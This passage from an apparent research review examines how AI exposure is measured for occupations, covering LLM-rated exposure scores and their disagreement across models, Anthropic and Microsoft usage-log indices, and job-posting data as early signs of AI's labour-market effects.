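Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the human annotators gave the same rating to 65.6% of tasks. On the simpler question of whether a task was E1, they agreed 80.8% of the time. But both gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who did that at random would agree about 75% of the time.

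The human ratings have their own weaknesses; for example, they scored barbers as fairly exposed. The annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they mostly rated activities without knowing which job each belonged to. Gambling cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier does it in person.

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compares ratings from three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) that applied the Eloundou rubric to identical tasks. Their ratings matched in as few as 57% of cases. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as highly exposed and another rated 51% that way. Accountants' exposure ranked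 high with Claude and much lower with Gemini.

These differences carry over into estimates of AI's effect on jobs. Yin and colleagues ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each model's scores. For individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimated effect on employment ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains, which slightly overstates the result because the positive estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, a researcher who used only one model could have reported either a harmful effect or no significant effect, without knowing that the result depended on the model.

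### Why ranks are more reliable than levels

The best defence of exposure scores is that they can rank occupations usefully even when their levels disagree. Henseke and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence. They had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across models, but the rank correlations between models were between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

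Changing the definition of exposure had a similar result. Henseke and colleagues normally count a task as exposed if AI cuts the time it takes by at least a quarter. When they raised the threshold to one half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the new ranking of workers had a 0.91 correlation with the old one.

This conflicts with Northwestern University's report that the rankings in the Yin study barely correlate. The format of the question may explain some of the difference. The original rubric makes a model choose one category for each task, while Henseke and colleagues let it spread probabilities over several. When they asked one of their models to choose a single category, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with its own probability-based ratings, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The single-category ratings were also worse at predicting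 who uses AI.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, also found high agreement between models, using a more detailed rubric. Their index estimates how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing a task well. An AI model scores each task from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether developers can simulate the setting cheaply. Occupation scores from their main model had a correlation of about 0.97 with those from each of two others. The correlation is high partly because 43.9% of tasks automatically score zero for requiring a body, and the models rarely disagreed about which tasks those were. For example, they all classified the work of dishwashers and stonemasons as physical.

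Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right either. Henseke and colleagues point out that the models may all have learned the same public opinions about which jobs AI threatens. Adding more models reduces errors specific to individual models, but not errors they all share.

### Do the scores measure AI or office work?

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested whether popular indices merely measure how cognitive an occupation's work is. Across 773 occupations, AIOE correlated at 0.85 with a measure of the cognitive ability an occupation requires, and GPT-4's exposure ratings correlated at 0.70. With manual ability, the correlations were −0.91 and −0.83. Occupations that score high on either index pay more on average, but this association turned negative once Rai controlled for cognitive ability.

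Some overlap with cognitive work is expected, since language models read, write and analyse. The overlap becomes a problem when researchers use the scores to find AI's effect on jobs, because any other shock to office work, such as remote work, then looks like an effect of AI. In the British data, exposure has a correlation of 0.82 with the share of an occupation's staff who work mainly from home. Henseke and colleagues found that new job adverts fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of the nine models supplied the scores. Once they allowed for a separate trend in occupations suited to remote work, the estimates were significantly positive for seven models and small and negative for two. This control may remove some of AI's real effect, so the reversal does not show that AI had none. But exposure and remote work are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their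 effects in these data.

Webb's patent scores avoid this problem because their correlation with cognitive ability is only 0.13. But they are almost unrelated to the other two indices, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.03. They may measure something about AI that the others miss, or something other than exposure to today's models. Rai notes that their validity is untested.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has collected seven exposure measures in one dataset. They come from only five studies, so they are not fully independent. The Lab also calculated a composite, an average weighted to capture as much as possible of what the measures have in common. It left out Webb's scores because they had so little in common with the rest. That makes sense for a summary, but if what the other measures share is mostly cognitive content, the composite will mostly reflect cognitive content too.

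*Your Job at Risk?* (2026), a Princeton thesis, has the same weakness. It compares eight indices and finds that GPT-4's β is consistently the most reliable, but it measures reliability as agreement with a factor estimated from those same indices. An index could therefore score well by being the best measure of office work rather than of exposure to AI.

Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared six of the Yale measures and the composite with recorded use of Claude in 586 occupations. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64, with the composite highest. The ordinary correlations, which also reflect the distances between values, were only 0.22 to 0.36. The scores therefore put occupations in roughly the right order but greatly understate how concentrated the use is. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of recorded use. The comparison covers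 only Claude, whose users write a lot of code, so use of a different assistant might have matched the scores better or worse.

### What the scores have predicted

Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could take over 47% of US jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, but the figure became famous as a forecast of job losses. As a forecast it has done badly so far, since US unemployment was about 4% in November 2026. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated 9% for OECD countries using workers' own descriptions of their tasks, which vary a lot within an occupation.

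Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking has held up poorly as a guide to which occupations are most exposed to language models. It gave both writers and software developers a probability of automation of about 4%, while Eloundou and colleagues placed similar jobs among the most exposed. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes the same shift more generally, from routine and lower-paid work in the older measures to analytical and managerial work in the newer ones. Henseke and colleagues' index has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

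Newer scores are better at predicting who uses AI. Henseke and colleagues divided British workers into fifths by exposure. Between the end of 2023 and the first half of 2024, the share who reported using AI at work rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth and fell from 9% to 7% in the least exposed fifth. The scores still helped predict use in a model that included nine existing exposure measures. Workers in jobs that people associate with AI may be more likely to call their software "AI", which would exaggerate the relationship, but the records of Claude use don't depend on what workers call it.

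Tests against employment have given mixed results:

- Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure was related to changes in employment or unemployment.
- EIG (2025), a think tank, ran several labour-market tests with five exposure measures and got consistent results across all of them, with little sign that AI was costing jobs.
- Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, found that exposed workers gained on average relative to others, particularly in occupations where firms do their own AI research and development.
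- A Californian tracker described in Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* found more unemployment claims from highly exposed workers who were also highly educated, in San Francisco or in the technology sector.

The best-known positive result, a fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, appears with several different indices. Other results depend more on which index is used. *Your Job at Risk?* repeated three employment analyses with different indices, and in two of them the choice of index considerably changed the size or significance of the estimates.

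Equitable Growth argues that the scores are conjecture, which nobody can verify yet because the evidence does not exist. This is too pessimistic about AI use, where the scores have passed some reasonable tests, but closer to the truth about jobs. An exposure score does not indicate whether employment will rise or fall, so neither job losses nor job gains can refute it. If employment does not fall in exposed occupations, the scores may be wrong, but firms may also have barely deployed AI, or lower prices may have brought in more customers.

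Earlier trends also complicate the tests. In Britain, the occupations ranked most exposed in 2017 tended to grow fastest over the following six or seven years, mostly before workers had access to capable chatbots. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was also narrowing before ChatGPT. A forecaster who extended either trend would get some predictions right for reasons unrelated to AI.

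### Why a fixed score cannot track diffusion

Researchers often calculate exposure scores once and then use them for years. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that policy analyses still rely on the 2023 scores and make little use of newer methods. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November study of working conditions, uses the 2023 scores alongside the 2021 AIOE scores, which predate ChatGPT.

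A fixed score can help compare occupations at one point in time, but it doesn't measure change. An economy's average exposure is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by their shares of employment. If the scores are fixed, the average changes only when employment shares change, so AI use could double in every occupation without affecting it.

Average exposure can even fall as AI spreads. Suppose 50 workers are in an occupation with a score of 0.8 and 50 are in one with a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.5. If AI displaces ten workers from the first occupation and they find jobs in the second, the average falls to 0.44. In Britain, average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023/24, but almost all of the rise came from people moving into more exposed occupations.

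Studies that use a fixed exposure score to follow employment over time compare exposed and unexposed occupations month by month. Because the score is fixed, every change in the gap between the two groups comes from the employment data. The score determines which occupations to compare, but it doesn't show whether firms in those occupations started using AI in 2023 or 2026.

Updating old exposure scores by having newer models rate the tasks again mixes up changes in AI with changes in the rater. When Henseke and colleagues used Google's models, mean exposure fell from 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then fell back to 0.35. AI became far more capable over the same period, so these figures do not measure its progress. Yin and colleagues, quoted by Northwestern University, warn that updating scores this way introduces a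 systematic bias.

Having one model rate every task twice, once for a description of a 2023 system and once for a description of a current one, would be cleaner. Mouchel and colleagues have built a similar index, designed to run on a schedule with dated releases and to re-rate a task only when the most relevant news and research about it has changed. If the models and instructions stay the same, a change in the score reflects new evidence. But more press coverage of AI in law firms, for example, could raise the scores of legal jobs even if the technology had not improved.

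Tomei and Klein Teeselink try to look further ahead by scoring what AI could learn to do. Power plant operators and railway conductors rank much higher on their index than on Eloundou and colleagues', because their work involves monitoring and control tasks whose results a computer can check. If developers do train AI on such tasks, today's scores will have understated those occupations' exposure, much as the 2013 scores understated that of writers.

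Even a fully up-to-date exposure score would measure capability rather than deployment. Forecasters can still use the ranking to choose which occupations to watch and to find those where AI use has the most room to grow. Payroll clerks and legal secretaries, for example, used Claude much less than their high exposure scores would suggest.

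## Usage logs: scoring tasks by what people do with AI

Companies that sell AI can see from their product logs which tasks people use it for. Anthropic has published such data on Claude since 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index, and describes some of the Index's measures as a "leading indicator" of AI's potential economic effects. The logs are much more detailed than surveys, but they cover one company's customers, and some studies have treated them as representative of the workforce.

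### From a conversation to an occupation

Suppose a manager at a lettings agency pastes a tenant's complaint into Claude and asks for a polite reply. The conversation becomes a data point in five steps:

1. Anthropic samples the conversation, either from Claude.ai, its consumer product, or from its application programming interface (API), through which firms build Claude into their own software.
2. Anthropic anonymises the text. Claude then answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use.
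3. A classifier called Clio matches the conversation to an O\*NET task. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, explain that it places the text and all the task descriptions in one mathematical space and picks the nearest task, here perhaps answering customers' complaints.
4. Claude labels how the manager worked with it. "Directive" conversations and "feedback loops" count as automation. "Task iteration", "validation" and "learning" count as complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation.
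5. Anthropic adds up the conversations by task and then by occupation. The published figure is a share, such as the percentage of conversations that match a customer service representative's tasks.

The fourth step involves some fine distinctions. For example, asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual counts as automation because it is a feedback loop, although it looks a lot like iterating on a task.

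The third step probably introduces more error, because classifiers tend to choose generic tasks. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, who compared chat logs with a survey of workers. More than 15% of ChatGPT chats matched the task "edit written materials or documents", but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list it. The top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of use in the chat logs, compared with 19% in the survey. Logs may therefore make AI use look more concentrated than it is.

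### Copilot's applicability score and ChatGPT's borrowed tasks

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft built a different measure from about 200,000 conversations that people had with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024. They matched the conversations to O\*NET's intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. If someone asks how to repair a printer, for example, the goal is to repair equipment and the action is to give instructions.

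An occupation's AI applicability score for user goals is the sum, over its activities, of

weight × covered × completion × scope

The weight is the activity's importance to the occupation. "Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which Copilot completes the task, and scope is the share in which it can help with at least a moderate part of the activity. A covered activity with a weight of 0.6, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.24 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate a second score for AI actions in the same way and average the two.

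The threshold limits the influence of any one group of users, because an activity with 5% of use counts no more than one with 0.05%. In Yin and Ogut's summary, computing occupations score 0.295 and sales occupations 0.292, even though computing tasks are far more common than sales tasks in Claude conversations. But once an activity passes the threshold, further use does not change the score, so the score is a poor measure of growth. The broad activities also produce some odd rankings. Food preparation and serving workers score higher (0.169) than managers (0.135), probably because activities such as giving people information are part of many jobs.

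OpenAI's research is most useful for showing who is asking, which Anthropic's task matching cannot do. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that over 70% of ChatGPT queries in a sample of 1.5 million were unrelated to a job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examined work use by linking US users' messages to their self-reported occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) summarises the results from more than 800,000 messages. It reports that 16.8% of work messages concerned a task that belongs to another occupation, and that the share was 43.5% when generic work such as writing emails was excluded. These figures imply that only about 39% of work messages were specific to any occupation.

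This affects every score based on task matching. When a marketer asks Claude to fix a website, the Index counts the conversation toward web developers' total. The marketer may have taken work from a developer or done something nobody would have paid a developer to do. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* adds that the messages don't show whether anyone used the output or had an expert check it.

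### What the 2026 releases show

People use Claude for many tasks, but their use is concentrated in a few. Anthropic's January 2026 report, based on data from November 2025, counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Fixing software errors alone accounted for 6%. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that the top ten's share had fallen to 19% by February. In the API, the top ten's share had risen from 28% in August 2025 to 33%.

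Part of the fall on Claude.ai reflects programmers moving to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API sample. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, which the classifier can match to different tasks, so one programming project can look like a broad range of work.

About 49% of occupations have had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in Claude's logs. The figure is cumulative, so it cannot fall, but it barely rose between November and February. According to TechInformed, Google's ATLAS report on its Gemini assistant found Gemini use in occupations that employ more than 88% of US workers, but in the median occupation, use passed Google's threshold for only 21% of tasks. The two companies use different thresholds, but both find some use in almost all occupations, and for only a small share of tasks in most of them.

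The automation share on Claude.ai rose from 41% in January 2025 to about 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November, and complementary use gained slightly more ground by February 2026. Extrapolating the rise up to August would have produced wrong forecasts for the next two releases. In the API, Anthropic's September 2025 report classed 77% of business use as automation, but by February 2026 that share had also "decreased sharply". This fall seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that work becomes more exposed to automation as it moves to the API. One possible reason for the fall is that the API sample by then contained much more use of Claude Code, which developers often supervise as it works.

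The type of product also affects how much people delegate. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Claude's chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and one human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. The automation share can therefore rise because customers switch products, even if their tasks and the models' capabilities stay the same.

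Business use through the API is spreading from software into office work. Computing tasks made up 46% of API traffic in November 2025. Office and administrative tasks made up 13%, up three percentage points since August, and Yin and Ogut put them at 17.6% in February. The logs also cover uses that few surveys would have had a category for. Automated trading and sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, each at least doubled their share of API use between November and February.

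Until this year, each of Anthropic's releases covered about a week of usage, which made comparisons between releases less reliable. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic now samples every day, and its data show that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

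Daily sampling has not yet led to frequent publication. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update. Session counts are also a rough guide to working time. In a separate November study of scientists, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of the scientists' time.

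### Observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, combined these logs with the β ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* into a score called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and the logs contain enough work-related use of Claude for that task. Automated use gets full weight, and complementary use gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

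The invented lettings administrator has ten tasks that take equal time, and AI could speed up seven of them. If the logs contain enough use of AI for four of those seven, one fully automated and three complementary, observed exposure is (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 10, or 25%, compared with a β of 50%.

Massenkoff and McCrory found that observed exposure was 33% in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 94% on the theoretical measure. Computer programmers had the highest observed score of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers scored 67%. Thirty percent of US workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

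The gap between 33% and 94% partly reflects how the score works, so it isn't a direct measure of the deployment still to come. Complementary use gets half weight, so if programmers and their colleagues used Claude in that way for every feasible task, the score would still reach only about 47%. Use of rival products doesn't count at all. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents thought AI could do more of their work than their occupation's observed exposure suggests. However, they were unusually heavy users, and they were reporting what AI could do rather than what they used it for.

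Massenkoff and McCrory tested the score against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional ten percentage points of observed exposure. There was no such relationship with β alone. The result suggests that usage data add some information to capability ratings, but the relationship is slight, and the test uses forecast rather than actual employment. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

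They also found no significant increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, although hiring of young workers into exposed occupations may have slowed.

### Whose work the logs contain

Yin and Ogut criticize scores built from logs for mixing how useful AI is for an occupation's tasks with how many people bring those tasks to one company's product. They measure the second by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment. The figures below are for Claude.ai in February 2026.

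| Occupational group | Share of conversations | Share of US employment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 32.3% | 3.4% | 9.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.7% | 8.8% | 0.08 |

In the API data, which Yin and Ogut treat as enterprise use, the computing group's share is 51.7% and its ratio 15.2.

In Yin and Ogut's model, the score from a platform is roughly the true exposure multiplied by this ratio, plus error. If the true exposure were 0.6 for computing and 0.1 for food preparation, a sixfold difference, the platform's scores would be about 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7 and 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, a more than 700-fold difference. Yin and Ogut correct for this by dividing each score by its ratio, which returns 0.6 and 0.1. More conversations from the same platform would not correct the scores, because they would come from the same kinds of users.

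One difference-in-differences analysis, repeated with different exposure scores, shows how much the choice of score matters. It used about 13 million records from US census surveys from 2015 to 2024 and treated 2023 as the start of the AI period. Before any reweighting, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, depending on the score. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest, even though both used scores based on Claude.ai data. The data behind the larger estimate were collected fourteen months later.

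Yin and Ogut put the consumer and enterprise data separately into a version of Massenkoff and McCrory's score. The consumer data gave employment losses in all three releases, while the enterprise data gave gains, none of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. When Yin and Ogut used the conversation shares directly, without the β ratings, both sources gave significant losses.

The factor of 1.9 also warrants some caution. The scores cover different occupations, so the samples ranged from 8.6 million to 12.3 million records. The differences between the employment estimates also fell just short of statistical significance, though those for wages were larger and clearly significant.

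Reweighting to match the workforce had a large effect:

| Exposure score | Original estimate (percentage points) | After reweighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory's score | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
| Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |

The first estimate became indistinguishable from zero, while the second remained significant. Yin and Ogut expected this order because Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely. They treat each pair of estimates as bounds on the true effect, because they assume that the choice of tasks within an occupation biases the result in the same direction as the mix of occupations.

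The reweighted scores also have problems. Observed exposure depends on whether use of a task passes a minimum, so doubling the number of programmers on Claude would not double programmers' score, but dividing by the ratio assumes that it roughly would. Dividing the computing group's 33% by the ratio would leave about 3.5%, which is hard to believe for software work in 2026. The most exposed occupations after reweighting are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. All are very large, so the new ranking may partly measure occupation size. If so, some of the 93% reduction comes from replacing a biased score with a noisy one. The experiment is convincing evidence that the estimate depends on the score, but weaker evidence that the true effect is close to zero.

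Yin and Ogut also repeated the test against official projections. Reweighting cut the difference in projected growth from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. Using other scores changed the result much more, from 1.50 points less growth with Copilot's score to 1.74 points more with ChatGPT's, although the ChatGPT data cover only broad occupational groups. A survey that asked workers whether they use AI gave 1.67 points more growth. The projections provide little support for observed exposure, because another reasonable measure of AI use gives the opposite result.

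Researchers still often rely on a single platform. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used Claude data for 321 occupations and concluded that high exposure had reduced real wage growth by 6.7%, with no detectable effect on employment. Yin and Ogut also found significant wage losses using Claude.ai data, but an effect of almost exactly zero using unadjusted Copilot data. For most of their scores, employment in exposed occupations was already following a different trend before 2023, so none of these estimates reliably measures AI's effect.

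### What a forecaster can use logs for

Logs are best at showing what users of one product do with it, soon after they do it. The February 2026 data came out in under six weeks and separated cold emails from customer support, which neither payrolls nor official surveys can do. Logs are good for noticing a new kind of use but much worse for showing how common it is. No log-based score that Yin and Ogut examined had a correlation above 0.41 with the share of workers in each occupation who say they use AI at work. It makes sense to take the number of users from a survey of workers and the mix of tasks from the logs.

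Usage shares can also hide growth. Suppose 40 of 100 conversations are about coding one year and 68 of 200 the next. Coding's share has fallen from 40% to 34%, but the number of coding conversations has risen by 70%. Forecasting deployment requires data on volume, but the Index mainly reports shares.

A vendor's usage logs omit people who don't use its product, and a customer who moves to a rival appears to have stopped using AI. If many programmers switched from Claude to ChatGPT, the Index would show a decline in coding even though their work had not changed. Comparing several vendors would help, but outsiders can rarely do so on equal terms. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data. In its pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data and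 gave them only aggregate results.

For measuring displacement, the most serious gap in usage logs is work that has left an occupation altogether. If an insurer replaces ten claims clerks with software that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no vendor's log records the change. If the software uses Claude through the API instead, the log shows a lot of automated claims processing, but not whether the clerks lost their jobs, moved to other work or never existed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), which shares its title with Microsoft's study, relied on interviews to find out. People at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

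## Job postings and hiring indices

If firms adjust to AI by hiring less, as people at the companies Anthropic interviewed described, their job postings should fall before their headcount does. Economists use the number of postings to measure labour demand, meaning how many workers employers want to hire. They also treat the wording of postings as a sign of AI adoption, because a firm that advertises for AI skills probably uses AI or plans to. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a bank might advertise for ten machine-learning engineers in the same month it stops advertising for a hundred clerks.

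### Why postings move first

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and a yearly turnover of 20%, so it hires 200 people a year to replace those who leave, with one posting per hire. It then gives some of the work to AI and halves its hiring to 100 a year.

| Months after the change | Monthly postings compared with before | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50% | 992 |
| 3 | −50% | 975 |
| 6 | −50% | 950 |
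| 12 | −50% | 900 |

In the first month, postings fall by half, while headcount falls by less than 1%, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Postings data also come out quickly. On 23 September 2026, FRED's *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), a daily series from the job site Indeed, included data up to 18 September. Official US job openings figures for October came out on 1 December.

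A fall in postings is hard to interpret because postings reflect the change in headcount, not its level. In the same example, if the firm only wants to shrink to 950 people, it can halve its hiring for six months and then return to 200 hires a year. Postings then recover completely, even though the firm still has 50 fewer jobs.

Postings also depend on how many people quit. If turnover at the firm fell to 10%, it would need only 100 hires a year to stay at 1,000 employees, so postings would halve with no change in headcount. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reported in its review of June 2026 that the share of US workers who quit each month had been 2% or lower for almost a year. Some of the weakness in US postings therefore comes from people staying in their jobs.

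### Have postings fallen where AI can do the work?

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo published an influential study of online vacancies in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. They found that workplaces whose tasks suited AI cut their hiring for non-AI positions. But any effect on employment or wages across whole industries and occupations was too small to detect, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025). Postings at individual workplaces therefore showed a change that aggregate employment data did not, although the study covered an older generation of AI.

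Research on the chatbot era is less consistent. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, found no sign that higher adoption leads to fewer postings. It compared adoption with postings one, three, six and twelve months later, using online job ads collected by the company Lightcast for September 2023 to November 2025.

The first measure of adoption was the share of firms in each of 72 industries that told the Census Bureau they used AI or planned to. Seven of the eight estimates were positive, but only one was statistically significant. The second measure, available for about a million firms, was the share of a firm's own earlier postings that asked for AI or machine-learning skills. Firms with a higher share advertised slightly more jobs up to six months later, but not twelve months later. Even if this relationship were entirely causal,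 AI adoption would have raised postings in 2025 by at most 0.13%.

Liu and Webber conclude that AI has not driven the slowdown in postings "even modestly". Their industry results seem too imprecise to support such a strong conclusion. Going by the six-month estimate and its standard error, an industry with ten percentage points more adoption could have posted anything from about 4% fewer jobs to 3% more. The firm-level results are much more precise, but firms that recruit for AI skills are unusual and may be expanding for other reasons. Liu and Webber also count all of a firm's postings together, so they would miss a change such as a bank replacing ads for clerks with ads for engineers. They acknowledge that AI may have hurt some occupations.

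Two other analyses of occupations, from regional Federal Reserve banks, both use Lightcast postings and exposure measures based on Anthropic's Claude logs, but their conclusions differ.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compares occupations with an AI exposure of at least 0.2 to all others. Postings fell in the exposed occupations relative to the rest, but the fall began before ChatGPT came out and did not clearly speed up afterwards. The gap stopped widening after 2023, whereas gradual displacement by AI should have kept widening it.

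In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Dallas Fed study, Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. Postings had fallen by an extra 5% by the end of 2023, and about 8% by early 2025, for every additional ten percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate. National data gave similar results. The decline was about as large among Texas firms that were in the data throughout, so new firms with few staff do not explain it. They estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

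Comparing occupations within an industry removes the effect of a slump at technology companies, but not the effect of a slump in one kind of job across all industries. If banks, retailers and hospitals all hired too many programmers in 2021, ads for this highly exposed occupation would later fall in every industry. The New York Fed found that the decline started early, so the Texas estimates may partly reflect this overhiring. Still, a fall of 2.6% is small enough to be within the range consistent with Liu and Webber's industry results.

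Researchers also disagree about whether the decline in postings is concentrated in junior jobs. This matters because weaker hiring probably explains the fall in young workers' employment in payroll data. Liberty Street Economics found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), a monthly dataset from a workforce-data company, the decline is heavily concentrated in junior roles. Tsyvinski's results on AI agents also point to non-senior jobs. The disagreement may come partly from how jobs are classified. Lightcast uses the text of the ad to decide whether a job is junior, while Revelio counts the lowest two levels of its own seven-level scale.

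The newest data suggest that demand for AI-exposed work is recovering. Revelio Labs put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at −29% in September 2026, compared with −40% in July. Indeed Hiring Lab wrote in its June review that the relationship between exposure and postings "appears to be flipping" from job destruction to job creation, partly because employers want people for AI-related roles. Software development postings were still about 27% below their February 2020 level. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the official job openings rate reached 4.6% in October, its highest since May 2024, with finance and professional services in the lead.

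Revelio's gap is either very noisy or mostly driven by something other than AI deployment. It changed by 11 percentage points in two months, which is much faster than firms adopt or abandon a technology. If falling postings measured deployment, the figures would also imply that firms were giving up AI.

### Advertising for AI skills as a sign of adoption

Indeed Hiring Lab counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its postings mentions AI. By this definition, adoption among US firms rose from about 2% in 2018 to 5.7% in November 2025. Liu and Webber got a similar figure from Lightcast data, 5.5% for 2025. The Census Bureau's survey put adoption at about 10% in 2025. The survey's figure was about 17% at the end of the year, after the Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

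Job postings give lower figures for AI adoption mainly because a firm can use AI without recruiting for it. An accountancy firm may give every employee a chatbot and never mention it in an ad. Liu and Webber regard a requirement for AI skills as a sign of particularly intensive use, so postings may track heavy deployment more closely than adoption.

The Indeed measure also depends on how many ads a firm posts. Among the 1% of firms with the most postings, almost half counted as adopters in 2025, compared with 1.3% of firms in the bottom third. Census data confirm that large firms adopt AI more, but part of the difference arises because posting more ads gives a firm more chances to mention AI. If every ad had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with five ads would have about a 5% chance of at least one mention, and a firm with 500 ads would have about a 99% chance. For the same reason, measured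 adoption could fall in a hiring slump even if no firm stopped using AI.

The share of all Indeed postings that mention AI reached a high of 3.3% in 2022, then fell, and did not start rising again until mid-2023. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the fall to weaker hiring for data and computing roles. As a result, the share did not reflect ChatGPT's rapid spread in the months after its release. It reached 4.2% at the end of 2025, 5.4% at the end of April 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, *US Labor Market Trends*, 2026), and 5.9% in June.

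Mentions of AI in job postings vary a lot in meaning. Indeed Hiring Lab analysed the text around them in US postings from July 2024 to June 2025. About 52% of the postings concerned building AI or using it directly, and 14% concerned AI tools for recruitment. Roughly a quarter had no clear context, such as those where the employer just called itself "an AI-first company". In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about recruitment, so a rise in mentions there would reflect the software restaurants use for hiring.

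The wording of job postings can be misleading. In Ontario, for example, employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in their job ads since January 2026 whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share of Ontario postings that mention AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The share also rose from 4% to 12% in the rest of Canada, where the law does not apply, partly because large retailers included the disclosure in ads for other provinces. Employers were mostly disclosing existing practices, so the increase shows that AI was common in recruitment but not that its use had tripled.

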